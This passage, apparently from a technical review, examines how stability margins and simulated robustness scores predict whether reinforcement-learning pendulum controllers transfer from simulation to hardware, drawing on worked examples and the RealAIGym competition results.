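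| Distance from upright | Time within it, stationary board | Time within it, moving board |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 61.5% | 47.5% |
| 4° | 91.3% | 79.5% |
| 6° | 98.5% | 93.7% |
| 8° | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Some of the apparent loss of precision on the moving board may come from the board's tilt. To measure the sim-to-real gap, Truong and colleagues would need to replay the recorded board motion in the simulator and calculate how long the pendulum spends near true vertical in both cases. The results show that the policy can balance on the real board under moderate tilting, but they come from two recordings, one with the board moving and one of 162 seconds with it stationary.

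The pendulum also disturbed the marble. A separate policy for steering the marble, trained directly on the hardware with the pendulum switched off, had succeeded in 56 per cent of its last 300 attempts. After Truong and colleagues switched the pendulum on, its success rate averaged 35 per cent over the next 69 attempts, falling to about 4 per cent during one run of 25. It then rose to 62 per cent over the following 58 attempts. The marble policy could recover because it was still learning, while the pendulum policy was fixed and depended on the variations included in its simulated training.

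## Gain and delay margins as predictors of transfer

Nearly all the policies that did badly on hardware had balanced the pendulum in simulation, so the simulated success rate did not predict which ones would do badly. A stability margin, which measures how far a particular error can grow before the pendulum falls, can sometimes predict this. An engineer can estimate the margin in simulation before the first hardware run.

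### What the margins measure

Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, define both kinds of margin by altering the policy's commands. For the gain margin, they multiply every command by a factor κ:

$$u_t = \kappa\,\pi(o_t)$$

Here o_t is the measurement at time t. The upper gain margin is the largest κ above 1 that leaves the system stable, and the lower gain margin is the smallest such κ below 1. A lower gain margin of 0.46 means that the motor can lose 54 per cent of its strength, so smaller values are better. For the delay margin, the policy receives an old measurement, and the margin is the longest delay d that leaves the system stable:

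$$u_t = \pi(o_{t-d})$$

| Margin | Physical errors it represents |
|---|---|
| Lower gain margin | A motor weaker than the model's, a low supply voltage, a heavier arm or pendulum |
| Upper gain margin | A motor stronger than the model's, lighter moving parts |
| Delay margin | Computation, communication, waiting between commands, smoothing of the estimated speeds |

A heavier pendulum has the same effect as a weaker motor because the arm has to carry it. In the linear equations, ignoring the arm's position, the gain (motor torque per radian of tilt) has to exceed J_a g/r. The pendulum's mass at the arm's tip contributes about three quarters of J_a on the Quanser machine, so adding 2 grams to the 24-gram pendulum raises the minimum gain by about 6 per cent.

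### Estimating a margin by testing

For a linear model, the margins follow from a short calculation. For a neural network, or a machine without a model, the engineer can find them by trial. To estimate the delay margin:

1. List the delays to consider, for example every 5 ms from 5 to 75 ms.
2. Start the pendulum near upright with the middle delay added, and check whether it stays within set limits. Repeat this several times.
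3. If every run succeeds, move to the middle of the longer delays. If any run fails, move to the middle of the shorter ones.
4. Stop when no delays remain between the longest success and the shortest failure.

If the true margin is 54 ms, the pendulum stays up with a delay of 40 ms, falls at 60, stays up at 50 and falls at 55. Four tests are enough to search 15 delays this way. The same search works for κ. On hardware, the result is the delay the machine tolerates in addition to the delay already in its loop.

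Turchetta and colleagues required five successful runs at each setting. Each run lasted 5 seconds, and during the last second the arm had to stay within 8 degrees of its target and the pendulum within 4 degrees of upright. An instability can go unnoticed in runs this short. In the example below, a delay of 55 ms is just past the limit, and the wobble takes about 2.3 seconds to grow by a factor of e. Turchetta and colleagues discarded some of the controllers they had first counted as stable because those controllers failed in longer simulations.

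Real delays also vary, while the test delay is constant. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a similar test on a simulated model car, with added camera delays of up to 300 ms. At 27 ms, the median delay on the real car, the steering error was only about 10 per cent larger than without delay. But the real delays came in bursts, so the paper recommends comparing the margin with the longest delays instead of the median. A pendulum with a 54 ms margin and a median delay of 20 ms could still fall if a few messages in a row were slow.

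### A worked example

Take the 12.9 cm pendulum with a fixed pivot, whose growth rate squared is 114, and a PD controller with gains of 250 and 20. These gains include the motor's strength, so

$$\ddot\alpha = 114\,\alpha - 250\,\alpha - 20\,\dot\alpha$$

Multiplying the command by κ gives

$$\ddot\alpha + 20\kappa\,\dot\alpha + (250\kappa - 114)\,\alpha = 0$$

The pendulum is stable if both coefficients are positive, which requires κ > 114/250. The lower gain margin is therefore 0.46. This model has no upper gain margin, because it contains no delay.

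Now let the command depend on the angle and speed a time d earlier. At the limit of stability the pendulum swings with constant size at some frequency ω. Substituting α = e^{jωt}, where j is the square root of −1, gives

$$(250 + 20j\omega)\,e^{-j\omega d} = \omega^2 + 114$$

The two sides must have the same size, so 250² + (20ω)² = (ω² + 114)², which gives ω = 18.0 radians per second. They must also have the same angle, so

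$$d = \frac{1}{\omega}\arctan\frac{20\,\omega}{250} \approx 54\ \text{ms}$$

Repeating the calculation with both gains scaled gives the following margins:

| Both gains multiplied by | Lower gain margin | Delay margin | Oscillation at the delay limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 77 ms | 0.7 Hz |
| 1 | 0.46 | 54 ms | 2.9 Hz |
| 2 | 0.23 | 32 ms | 6.2 Hz |
| 4 | 0.11 | 18 ms | 12.7 Hz |

Stiffer feedback tolerates a greater loss of gain but less delay. This fits Lutter and colleagues' robust policy, which made strong corrections and coped with added weight but chattered on the hardware. The last column can help diagnose failures. If the pendulum topples without oscillating, the gain is probably too low, and if it shakes rapidly, the gain is probably too high for the delay.

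A machine can tolerate less added delay than its delay margin, because the control loop already contains some delay. In the earlier example, a command every 20 ms gave an average delay of 30 ms. The original gains would then tolerate about 24 ms more, but gains four times larger could not balance the pendulum at all. Abbasciano and colleagues found a delay margin of this kind by lengthening the sampling interval, with the limit at an average delay of about 47 ms.

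### Controllers tuned for their margins

Turchetta and colleagues used these margins to choose balancing controllers for a Quanser Furuta pendulum. Each controller was linear, with four parameters that multiplied the two measured angles and the two estimated speeds. The reward penalized the squares of the pendulum angle, arm angle and voltage, with weights of 10, 1 and 8 respectively.

Turchetta and colleagues compared three ways of tuning in simulation. One used ordinary Bayesian optimisation to find the highest reward. The other two searched for a high reward together with either a large delay margin or a good lower gain margin. Each of these two searches produces a Pareto front, the set of controllers that no other tested controller beats on both measures. At each step, the search tries the controller predicted to extend this front the most. They then chose a controller near the bend in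 the front, beyond which a small improvement in one measure brings a large loss in the other.

Each method produced five controllers, each from a 200-step search. Turchetta and colleagues ran every controller on the machine five times in each of four conditions, and counted a run as a failure if the pendulum tilted by more than 20 degrees.

| Hardware condition | Failures, reward alone | Failures, reward and delay margin | Failures, reward and lower gain margin |
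|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise added to the motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise added to the encoder readings | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 grams added to the pendulum | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The controllers tuned for reward alone also had the lowest average reward on the standard machine, −0.150, where zero is perfect. Those tuned for delay margin averaged −0.044, and those tuned for lower gain margin averaged −0.003. The reward-only controllers that failed did so after about one second, compared with three to five seconds for the delay-tuned ones.

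Each percentage summarises 25 runs but only five controllers, and runs of the same controller tend to end the same way. If the 80 per cent came from four controllers that always failed, then four of the five reward-only controllers failed and none of the five gain-tuned ones did. If tuning made no difference, all four failures would fall in the reward-only group about once in 42 times. The evidence that margins helped is fairly strong, but the failure rates are rough. For example, the lower failure rate of the delay-tuned controllers with added noise rests on three runs.

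Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the lower gain margin did better because its estimates are less noisy. The worked example offers another possible reason. In it, the delay margin grows as the gains fall and is longest just before the feedback becomes too weak to hold the pendulum up. A search that rewards delay tolerance and penalizes voltage could therefore end up with gains close to the minimum. The added-mass test fits this explanation, because adding 2 grams acts like a small loss of gain and raised the failure rate of the delay-tuned controllers from 32 to 84 per cent.

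In a second experiment, they tuned two controllers directly on the machine in 70 steps each, one for reward alone and one for reward and lower gain margin. Each then had five runs in every condition:

| Change to the machine | Failures, reward alone | Failures, with gain margin | Return, reward alone | Return, with gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 g added | 0% | 0% | −0.101 | −0.031 |
| 9 g added | 100% | 0% | −0.669 | −0.026 |
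| 10 g and 8 cm added | 100% | 0% | −0.711 | −0.026 |
| 5 g added, with motor and sensor noise | 0% | 0% | −0.259 | −0.366 |

The non-robust controller earned a higher return in the last condition, although the paper describes the robust one as consistently better. If the robust controller had higher gains, it would have turned more sensor noise into voltage, which the reward penalizes. Before tuning for a gain margin, an engineer with noisy encoders should therefore check how much the controller amplifies the noise.

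This comparison shows that tuning for a margin can help even without a simulator, but it covers only two controllers. Neither experiment shows whether the method works for neural networks. A few hundred trials can cover the useful range of four parameters, but a policy network may have thousands of weights.

### Optimal controllers without a margin

Optimising a controller without explicitly requiring robustness may not make it tolerate much delay, even with the stability margins that LQR guarantees. When an LQR controller acts continuously and measures every state, its lower gain margin is at most 0.5, its upper gain margin is infinite, and it tolerates at least 60 degrees of phase lag. A delay d causes a lag of ωd radians at frequency ω, so at 80 radians per second a lag of 60 degrees corresponds to a delay of only 13 ms.

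Doyle's example of 1978 removes the guarantee by hiding part of the state. The machine has two states, and a sensor measures only the first:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + \kappa u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

Here w is a random disturbance of strength σ, v is sensor noise of strength 1, and κ is the motor's strength, which the designer assumes is 1. The optimal controller minimises the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². It runs a model of the machine, corrects it with each measurement and multiplies the estimated states by fixed feedback gains. Both feedback gains equal f = 2 + √(4 + q), and both correction gains equal d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

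If κ is not 1, the controller's internal model predicts the effect of each command incorrectly, and the feedback acts on the wrong estimate. The combined system can be stable only if

$$1 - \frac{d + f - 4}{2df} < \kappa < 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

With q and σ both equal to 1,000, this range runs from 0.972 to 1.0009. Increasing q or σ lowers the upper limit further, and increasing both can make the range arbitrarily small. Even when both are close to zero, the range is no wider than 0.875 to 1.0625.

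Reinforcement learning can find the same fragile solution. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* applies a simple policy search to a digital version of the example. The best controller it found had a cost 8.3 per cent above the optimum and tolerated only gain factors from 0.963 to 1.011. In a second example, a machine with a flexible part, 25 searches produced controllers with similar costs, between 0.0075 and 0.0085, but the gain increase they were guaranteed to tolerate ranged from 1.3 to 31 per cent.

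Multiplying each command in training by 1 + δ, with δ random and up to 0.4 in size, increased the margins. Larger variations gave larger margins but worse performance. Adding more random disturbance during training did not help. In Doyle's example, it makes the margins smaller because the optimal estimator then corrects itself more strongly. A disturbance pushes the machine from outside without changing how it responds to commands, so only varying the gain trains the policy for a motor of the wrong strength.

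Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, show that fragile problems of this kind also need more data. Let s be both the penalty on motor effort and the amount of sensor noise in their version of the example. With N recorded runs, the expected cost above the optimum is at least proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N s^{3/2}}$$

Halving s therefore requires about 2.8 times as much data to get the same result. The bound applies to any method of learning a linear controller from recorded data, and giving the controller a memory of earlier measurements does not remove it.

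They also show that a digital LQR controller can have almost no upper gain margin even when it measures every state. In their example, increasing the gain by a fraction 2√s, or 2 per cent when s is 0.0001, is enough to make the system unstable. But without control, the states in this example double at every time step, while the tilt of the Quanser pendulum grows by about 12 per cent between commands at 120 commands per second.

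Lee and colleagues call their example contrived, and Doyle's is also unusual because the same disturbance acts equally on both states. A desktop pendulum is unlikely to be as fragile as these examples. Each controller's margin is still worth calculating or measuring, especially if the controller estimates speeds from angles, because neither a high reward nor a proof of optimality guarantees a margin.

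### Errors in gain and delay together

Gain and delay margins each account for only one kind of error, but a real machine has both. In the worked example, the pendulum tolerates either a motor twice as strong as expected or a delay of 50 ms, but not both together, because doubling the gains reduces the delay margin to 32 ms.

A disk margin covers such combinations. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, multiply the signal in the control loop by a complex number, whose size represents a change of gain and whose angle represents a phase lag. In the symmetric version, which treats increases and decreases of gain alike, this number can be any

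$$\frac{2+\delta}{2-\delta}, \qquad |\delta| < a$$

and the disk margin is the largest a for which the system remains stable. Let L(jω) describe how the loop changes the size and phase of a signal at frequency ω. The margin is then

$$a_{\max} = \min_\omega \left|\frac{2\,(1+L(j\omega))}{1-L(j\omega)}\right|$$

It guarantees stability for gain factors between (2 − a)/(2 + a) and (2 + a)/(2 − a).

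Suppose the loop in the worked example has a 20 ms delay. If only the gain changes, the loop stays stable for gain factors from 0.46 to 3.5. The disk margin is about 0.61, which guarantees stability only for gain factors from 0.53 to 1.9 if the phase is unchanged, or for up to 34 degrees of phase lag if the gain is unchanged. But it also covers every combination of gain and phase errors inside the disk. The smallest combined error that makes the pendulum unstable occurs at about 14 radians per second, and an engineer can use that frequency to decide which part of the model to check.

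Seiler and colleagues give an extreme example of a system that stays stable when its gain alone is multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2.1, or when phase lag alone increases by up to 45 degrees, but becomes unstable when both change slightly at once. They warn that automatic optimisation can improve the separate gain and phase margins while reducing the margin for simultaneous changes. Simple controllers rarely have enough freedom for this to happen, which may be why tuning for a single margin worked for Turchetta and colleagues, but the risk is greater with a neural network.

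The pendulum itself limits the combined margin. If its tilt grows at rate λ and the loop contains a delay d, no linear controller can tolerate all combined errors up to a given fraction of the command if that fraction exceeds e^{−λd}. For the Quanser pendulum, with λ = 13.9 per second and a delay of 30 ms, this limit is 0.66. At 100 ms it would be 0.25. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) demonstrates such limits with an extendable pointer balanced by hand. Shortening the pointer makes it fall faster, while the person's reaction time stays the same.

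*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) presents a way to train networks with a guaranteed disk margin. After each step of PPO, the program searches for a proof that the new network has the required margin. If it finds none, it replaces the weights with nearby ones for which a proof exists. The proof relies only on the fact that each activation function, the nonlinear element in a network, returns a value between zero and its input. This makes the proof tractable, but the program may reject some networks that do have the margin.

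One study tested a method for training networks with guaranteed stability margins in simulation, on a cart carrying a flexible rod. It required a disk margin of 0.353, which guarantees stability when the loop gain is multiplied by any factor from 0.70 to 1.43. The network with this guarantee earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000, compared with about 1,500 for a linear controller with the same guarantee and about 3,000 for networks without one. The proof covers a simplified model with a rigid rod, while the training simulator let the rod bend. The rod also does not fall over as an upright pendulum does, so the result is weak evidence of how large a margin a network could guarantee on a Furuta pendulum.

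*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) extends the idea from stability to performance. A second network learns a storage function, a measure similar to stored energy, on which the proof depends. The algorithm can also check a controller whose weights are already fixed.

### The local gains of a neural network

A neural policy's local gains are the derivatives of its output with respect to each input, and they vary with the state. Kawachi (2025), in *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps*, compared these gains with ones that worked on a two-wheeled balancing robot, whose 110:1 gearbox adds a lot of friction.

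Kawachi first tuned a linear controller on the robot by trial and error and recorded the range in which each gain worked:

| Measured quantity | Lowest working gain | Chosen gain | Highest working gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Below 1 | 13 | 20 or more |
| Speed | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| Tilt | 25 | 31 | 40 |
| Rate of tilt | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 to 3.0 |

Dividing the limits by the chosen value gives a kind of gain margin for each measurement. The tilt gain, for example, could range from 0.81 to 1.29 times its chosen value.

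Kawachi then trained two recurrent networks, which have an internal memory, in simulation with randomized masses, lengths and damping. The training of one network included a penalty on the difference between its average local gains and the gains that had worked:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_s\left|\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right] - k_s\right|$$

Here F is the force the network commands, s is one of the four measured quantities, and k_s is the corresponding gain, with its sign chosen to match the direction of the force. The two networks tracked the upright position almost equally well in training, but the local gain for the rate of tilt fluctuated between about 1 and 4 without the penalty and stayed below 2 with it.

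Both networks balanced the real robot. The one trained without the penalty oscillated at about 5 Hz, and its tilt rate exceeded 5 radians per second, while the tilt rates of the other network and the linear controller stayed mostly under 2.5. In simulation, the oscillating network had settled fastest. Excessive gain combined with delay is a plausible cause of the oscillation, since the time between commands on the robot varied from 10 to 30 ms.

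The hardware runs did not isolate the effect of the penalty, because Kawachi used a different correction factor for each controller when converting force to motor command. The factor was 1.2 for the linear controller, 1.5 for the network with the penalty and 2.0 for the network without it. A larger factor gives a smaller motor command for the same force, so the network without the penalty had its commands reduced the most, yet it still oscillated. This makes high gain a more convincing explanation for the oscillation.

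The network with the penalty settled only as fast as the linear controller, and Kawachi sometimes had to repeat the training to get a stable network. The penalty acts on an average, so high gains near upright could cancel out low gains elsewhere. Anyone using local gains to predict transfer should calculate them at upright and at several small tilts, then calculate the delay margin for each set.

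### Where margins stop describing the task

Gain and delay margins describe small movements around one position. A network's local gains predict these movements well near upright, but they predict larger movements less well because the motor's voltage is limited. Once the motor is at full voltage, a larger tilt produces no larger command, so the effective gain falls. A policy with too much local gain for its delay may start to oscillate, but the oscillation stops growing once the effective gain is low enough. The pendulum then chatters indefinitely without falling, even though the linear calculation correctly classifies upright as unstable.

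At some sampling intervals, Abbasciano and colleagues' simulated pendulum wobbled steadily near upright from some starting states but fell from others. A margin search that always starts near upright would miss these falls, because a margin does not measure the region of attraction.

Swing-up has no resting position to test around, so an engineer has to use task success instead of stability as the criterion. Turchetta and colleagues note that their definitions allow this, although they tested only balancing, which they describe as mildly nonlinear. Two parts of the procedure then need to change.

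The engineer should vary the simulated motor's strength directly instead of multiplying the command. If a policy already uses full voltage, multiplying its command by 1.2 changes nothing, while a motor that is 20 per cent stronger swings the pendulum up faster. Menzenbach varied the motor's strength by changing its simulated resistance.

Bisection is also unreliable for swing-up, because it assumes that a policy that fails at one level of error will fail at every higher level. A slightly weak motor might bring the pendulum up too slowly to catch, while a weaker one might make it take an extra swing and arrive at a good speed. Testing values across the whole range and plotting the success rate at each is more reliable.

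The success rate may also fall gradually, without a clear limit. Truong and colleagues conclude from simulated tests at 5 and 10 ms that their policy tolerates more than the roughly 5 ms of delay on their machine. Whether 10 ms lies within its delay margin depends on the required success rate, which the user has to set before the test.

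## Whether simulated robustness scores predict hardware results

A gain or delay margin covers one kind of error. To compare whole controllers, benchmark organisers often simulate many kinds of error and average the results into one robustness score. The RealAIGym double-pendulum competitions make it possible to check whether these scores predict hardware results, because their organisers published both. In the 2024 round, the acrobot entry with the lowest simulated robustness score came first on hardware.

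### How the competition scored controllers

In 2024 each run lasted 10 seconds and started with the double pendulum hanging down. A run succeeded if the tip was more than 45 cm above the base at the end. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* defines a performance score for each run:

$$S_p = c_{\text{succ}}\left[1 - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i}\tanh(w_i c_i)\right]$$

Here c_succ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The five penalties c_i are for swing-up time, energy, torque, abrupt changes in torque, and speed, and each has a weight w_i. For example, a swing-up that takes 1.5 seconds loses about 0.05 points for time.

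The robustness score comes from simulation alone:

$$S_r = 1 - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i} f_i$$

where f_i is the share of swing-ups that fail under the i-th kind of perturbation. The six kinds are:

| Perturbation | What changes in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Model error | One physical parameter at a time, while the controller keeps the original values |
| Velocity noise | Random errors in the measured speeds |
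| Torque noise | Random errors in the motor torque |
| Slow motor | At each step, the torque moves only part of the way to the commanded value |
| Delay | All measurements arrive late |
| Random pushes | Extra torque that follows one of 50 random profiles |

The first five each have 21 levels of severity, and for model error the organisers repeated the 21 levels for every parameter.

Averaging can hide a serious weakness. A controller that failed every delay test and passed all the others would still score 0.83. The score also depends on how far the organisers extend each range. A controller that tolerates up to 20 ms of delay passes about half the delay tests if they go up to 40 ms, and about a quarter if they go up to 80 ms. The tests apply one perturbation at a time, so the score doesn't measure how well a controller handles combined errors.

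On hardware, the organisers calculated only the performance score and averaged it over ten runs, during which both motors added random disturbances that the teams did not know in advance. They also changed the score's weights, so that abrupt torque changes counted one-fortieth as much as in simulation. Subtracting the hardware score from the simulated one therefore does not give the sim-to-real gap.

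### The four finalists of 2024

MC-PILCO, short for Monte Carlo Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control, learns a Gaussian-process model of the machine from recorded motion. It improves the policy on simulated runs of that model, tries the policy on the machine and adds the new recording to its data. The team added random disturbances to the simulated runs. MC-PILCO learned from the organisers' simulator in the simulation phase and from the real pendulum in the hardware phase.

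AR-EAPO is related to PPO and maximises the long-run average reward plus a bonus for varied actions. The bonus discourages the policy from holding the pendulum still, so during training the policy repeatedly swings the pendulum up and lets it fall, practising from many states. AR-EAPO needed about 20 million simulated steps and used neither domain randomization nor hardware data.

*AI Olympics challenge with Evolutionary Soft Actor Critic* (2024) describes EvolSAC, a competition entry that first trains a policy with SAC. It then tries random variations of the network's weights and favours those that raise the competition's performance score. The entry also used some domain randomization.

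HistorySAC gives SAC the joint speeds from the previous eleven steps. It was trained on several of the parameter sets obtained by fitting the simulator to the first 1.5 seconds of recorded hardware runs.

| Controller | Acrobot: simulated robustness | Acrobot: hardware score | Acrobot: successes | Pendubot: simulated robustness | Pendubot: hardware score | Pendubot: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
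| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 0.36 | 10/10 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 10/10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 0.34 | 8/10 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 10/10 |
| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 0.03 | 1/10 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 7/10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0/10 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 2/10 |

### What four entries can show

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. If d is the difference between an entry's two ranks and n the number of entries, then

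$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

On the acrobot, HistorySAC ranks first for simulated robustness and third on hardware, AR-EAPO ranks second on both, EvolSAC ranks third and fourth, and MC-PILCO ranks fourth and first. The squared rank differences add up to 14, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. On the pendubot they add up to 8, and ρ is 0.2.

Four entries are too few to draw much from either correlation. If the rankings were unrelated, all 24 possible orders would be equally likely, and 9 of them give a correlation of −0.4 or lower, while 11 give 0.2 or higher. Even perfect agreement would occur by chance one time in 24.

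The correlations also depend on very small differences in hardware scores. In the *IROS 2024 acrobot results* from DFKI, the German research centre that runs the leaderboards, MC-PILCO averaged 0.359 and AR-EAPO averaged 0.343. AR-EAPO's eight successful runs averaged 0.43, so one more success would have put it first and changed the correlation from −0.4 to 0. On the pendubot, AR-EAPO led by 0.01. If the two had swapped places, the correlation would have dropped from 0.2 to −0.4.

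A more basic problem is that MC-PILCO's two scores belong to different policies. The policy with a robustness score of 0.24 learned from the unperturbed simulator and did badly when the simulator's parameters changed. The policy that won on hardware learned from the real machine, including effects that the simulator lacked. The hardware result is good evidence for learning from hardware data but cannot show whether the simulated score was wrong.

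EvolSAC's result is also hard to interpret because its team could not attend the conference and did not adjust the controller to the machine there. The other teams had the chance to do so. Some of EvolSAC's failures may therefore be due to a lack of preparation.

The strongest evidence against using the score to predict hardware results is the comparison between AR-EAPO and HistorySAC on the acrobot. Their simulated robustness differed by only 0.02, yet on hardware AR-EAPO succeeded in eight of ten runs and HistorySAC in one. The organisers attribute AR-EAPO's success to the varied motion in its training. Testing with the six perturbations did not reveal this difference, whatever its cause.

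### The first round

*Reinforcement Learning for Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which used a similar robustness score without the random pushes. MC-PILCO again learned from scratch on the hardware. The SAC entry, by Zhang and colleagues, switches to LQR near upright, as does a DQN entry on the pendubot. The organisers added a time-varying LQR controller (TVLQR), which follows a precomputed swing-up path, for comparison.

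| Controller | Acrobot: simulated robustness | Acrobot: hardware score | Pendubot: simulated robustness | Pendubot: hardware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVLQR | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.950 | 0.547 |
| SAC | 0.820 | No success | 0.896 | 0.298 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.595 | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| DQN | – | – | 0.226 | No success |

The paper's text gives SAC's robustness score on the pendubot as 0.986, but its table gives 0.896. The table is probably right, because the same sentence in the text ranks SAC below TVLQR, which scored 0.950. With the table's value, the rank correlation between simulated robustness and hardware results is 0.4 on the pendubot. For the three acrobot controllers, it is 0.5.

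In the two rounds, the simulated robustness score appears to predict hardware results better when MC-PILCO is excluded. That leaves ten pairs of controllers that competed on the same machine in the same year. In eight pairs, the controller with the higher robustness score also did better on hardware, and in each of the other two the robustness scores differed by only 0.02. Among the 11 pairs that include MC-PILCO, the rankings agree in three. Some pairs share controllers, so the ten pairs are weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons, but they suggest that much of the disagreement comes from giving MC-PILCO a new policy for the hardware phase.

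Even so, the scores were poor predictors of whether a controller would succeed on hardware. SAC scored 0.82 on the acrobot but never swung up the real machine. Among these entries, the high scorers ranged from no successes to ten out of ten.

### The rounds after 2024

The 2025 round replaced the robustness score with a test of recovery. At 15 random moments in a 60-second simulated run, the program switched the controller off for 0.2 seconds and moved the pendulum to a new state. The score was the share of the minute that the tip spent above the 45 cm line. DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Simulation Results* and DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Acrobot Real System Results* list four entries in common:

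| Controller | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AR-EAPO | 0.658 | 0.616 |
| VIMPPI | 0.648 | 0.364 |
| AcadosMPC | 0.630 | 0.755 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.307 | 0.566 |

The rank correlation between simulated robustness scores and hardware results is exactly 0. The top three simulated scores are within 0.03 of each other and come from a single random sequence of interruptions, so another sequence might have changed their order. On hardware, the same three controllers differed by up to 0.39.

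*Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem* describes AcadosMPC, an entry that uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion and carries out only the first command. According to DFKI's *3rd AI Olympics with RealAIGym at ICRA 2025* (2025), AcadosMPC won on both physical machines. It had come third in simulation on the acrobot and, according to DFKI's *ICRA 2025 Pendubot Simulation Results*, on the pendubot.

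In 2026 the organisers dropped the simulation stage. DFKI's *Benchmarking Global Swing-Up Policies on CloudPendulum Hardware* (2026) defines the final score as the average of 16 runs, four on each of four pendulums. The organisers planned to change the pendulums' masses or lengths for the final, but abandoned this after teams struggled in the qualifying stage. Both finalists used model predictive control. LAR's *Our lab wins both tracks of the 4th AI Olympics with RealAIGym* (2026) reports that the winners, from the University of Patras, took first place on both machines.

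This round has no simulated score to check, but the winners measured robustness on hardware before the final. Their paper, *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, reports ten runs on each machine without disturbances and ten in which the motor applied a random torque for 0.1 seconds. The pendubot controller succeeded in every run. The acrobot controller succeeded in all ten undisturbed runs and seven of the disturbed ones, and the disturbances reduced its median time upright from 51 to 42 seconds out of 60. It also needed a small torque at the supposedly passive joint to compensate for friction.

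### A bound on the optimality gap

The competition score measures how well a finished policy performs under chosen perturbations. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) proposes a different kind of simulated score, which estimates how much performance a policy loses because its training covered only a limited number of simulators.

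Let J(π, p) again be the expected return that domain randomization averages over its distribution of parameters p. The optimality gap of a candidate policy π_c is

$$G(\pi_c) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_p\left[J(\pi,p)\right] - \mathbb{E}_p\left[J(\pi_c,p)\right]$$

It is the difference between the best average return that any single policy could earn over the whole distribution and the candidate's average return. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the best policy is unknown and the distribution contains infinitely many simulators. The method, called SPOTA, estimates an upper bound as follows:

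1. Draw a set of simulators at random and train the candidate on them.
2. Draw several new sets. On each, train a reference policy, starting from the candidate's weights.
3. Run the candidate and the reference policy on every simulator in the reference policy's set, with the same starting states and sensor noise. Record how much more the reference policy earns.
4. If the reference policy earns less than the candidate, look for another reference policy that does better on that simulator. If there is none, record zero.
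5. Resample the recorded differences many times and calculate an upper confidence limit for their average.
6. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and start again.

The comparison favours the reference policies, because each has trained on the simulators where the comparison takes place. Their lead over the candidate therefore tends to overstate the true gap, which is why it can serve as an upper bound. With D for the average difference and Q for the value below which a fraction α of the resampled averages fall, the limit is

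$$G_{\text{upper}} = 2D - Q$$

If the average difference is 50 and 5 per cent of the resampled averages are below 44, the limit is 56, with about 95 per cent confidence.

The argument holds only if the training algorithm finds the best policy for each set, which algorithms such as PPO cannot guarantee. If the algorithm never learned to balance the pole, the candidate and reference policies would have almost the same low return. The bound would then be close to zero, and the procedure would accept a useless policy. An engineer therefore has to check the return as well as the bound.

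The method needs no hardware data, but it assumes that the real machine resembles a draw from the simulated distribution. The bound applies to the average loss over that distribution, so the loss on any one machine can exceed the bound. The method also needs many training runs, with 11 per round when there are ten reference policies.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters tested the policies on a Quanser cart-pole and on a plate that tilts to keep a ball centred. They compared SPOTA with PPO trained on the nominal model and with EPOpt, a form of domain randomization that concentrates on the simulators where the policy does worst. The PPO policy succeeded in 2 of 40 runs on the ball-balancer and in none of 10 on the cart-pole. The SPOTA and EPOpt policies transferred in most cases.

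This is good evidence for domain randomization but weak evidence that the bound predicts transfer, since EPOpt's policies also transferred without one. The final bounds were 46 on the ball-balancer and 55 on the cart-pole, in units of return. Testing whether a smaller bound predicts better transfer would have required several policies with different bounds on the same machine. The cart-pole also showed a larger sim-to-real gap for every method, which the experimenters attribute to effects such as wear in a plastic gear. The simulator did not model that wear, so no bound computed from simulation could have included the resulting loss.

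### A vehicle that kept its ranking

Simulated and real rankings agreed better in a 2026 experiment that used the same controllers in both places. Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, combined three steering controllers with two route planners on a model car a tenth of full size. They built a matching simulated track and ran each of the six combinations five times in simulation and five times on the car. The rank correlation depended strongly on the measure:

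| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Unevenness of speed commands | 0.94 |
| Distance from the planned path | 0.89 |
| Unevenness of turning commands | 0.77 |
| Mission time | 0.60 |
| Heading error | 0.37 |
| Distance from the goal at the end | 0.03 |
| Distance driven relative to the plan | −0.71 |

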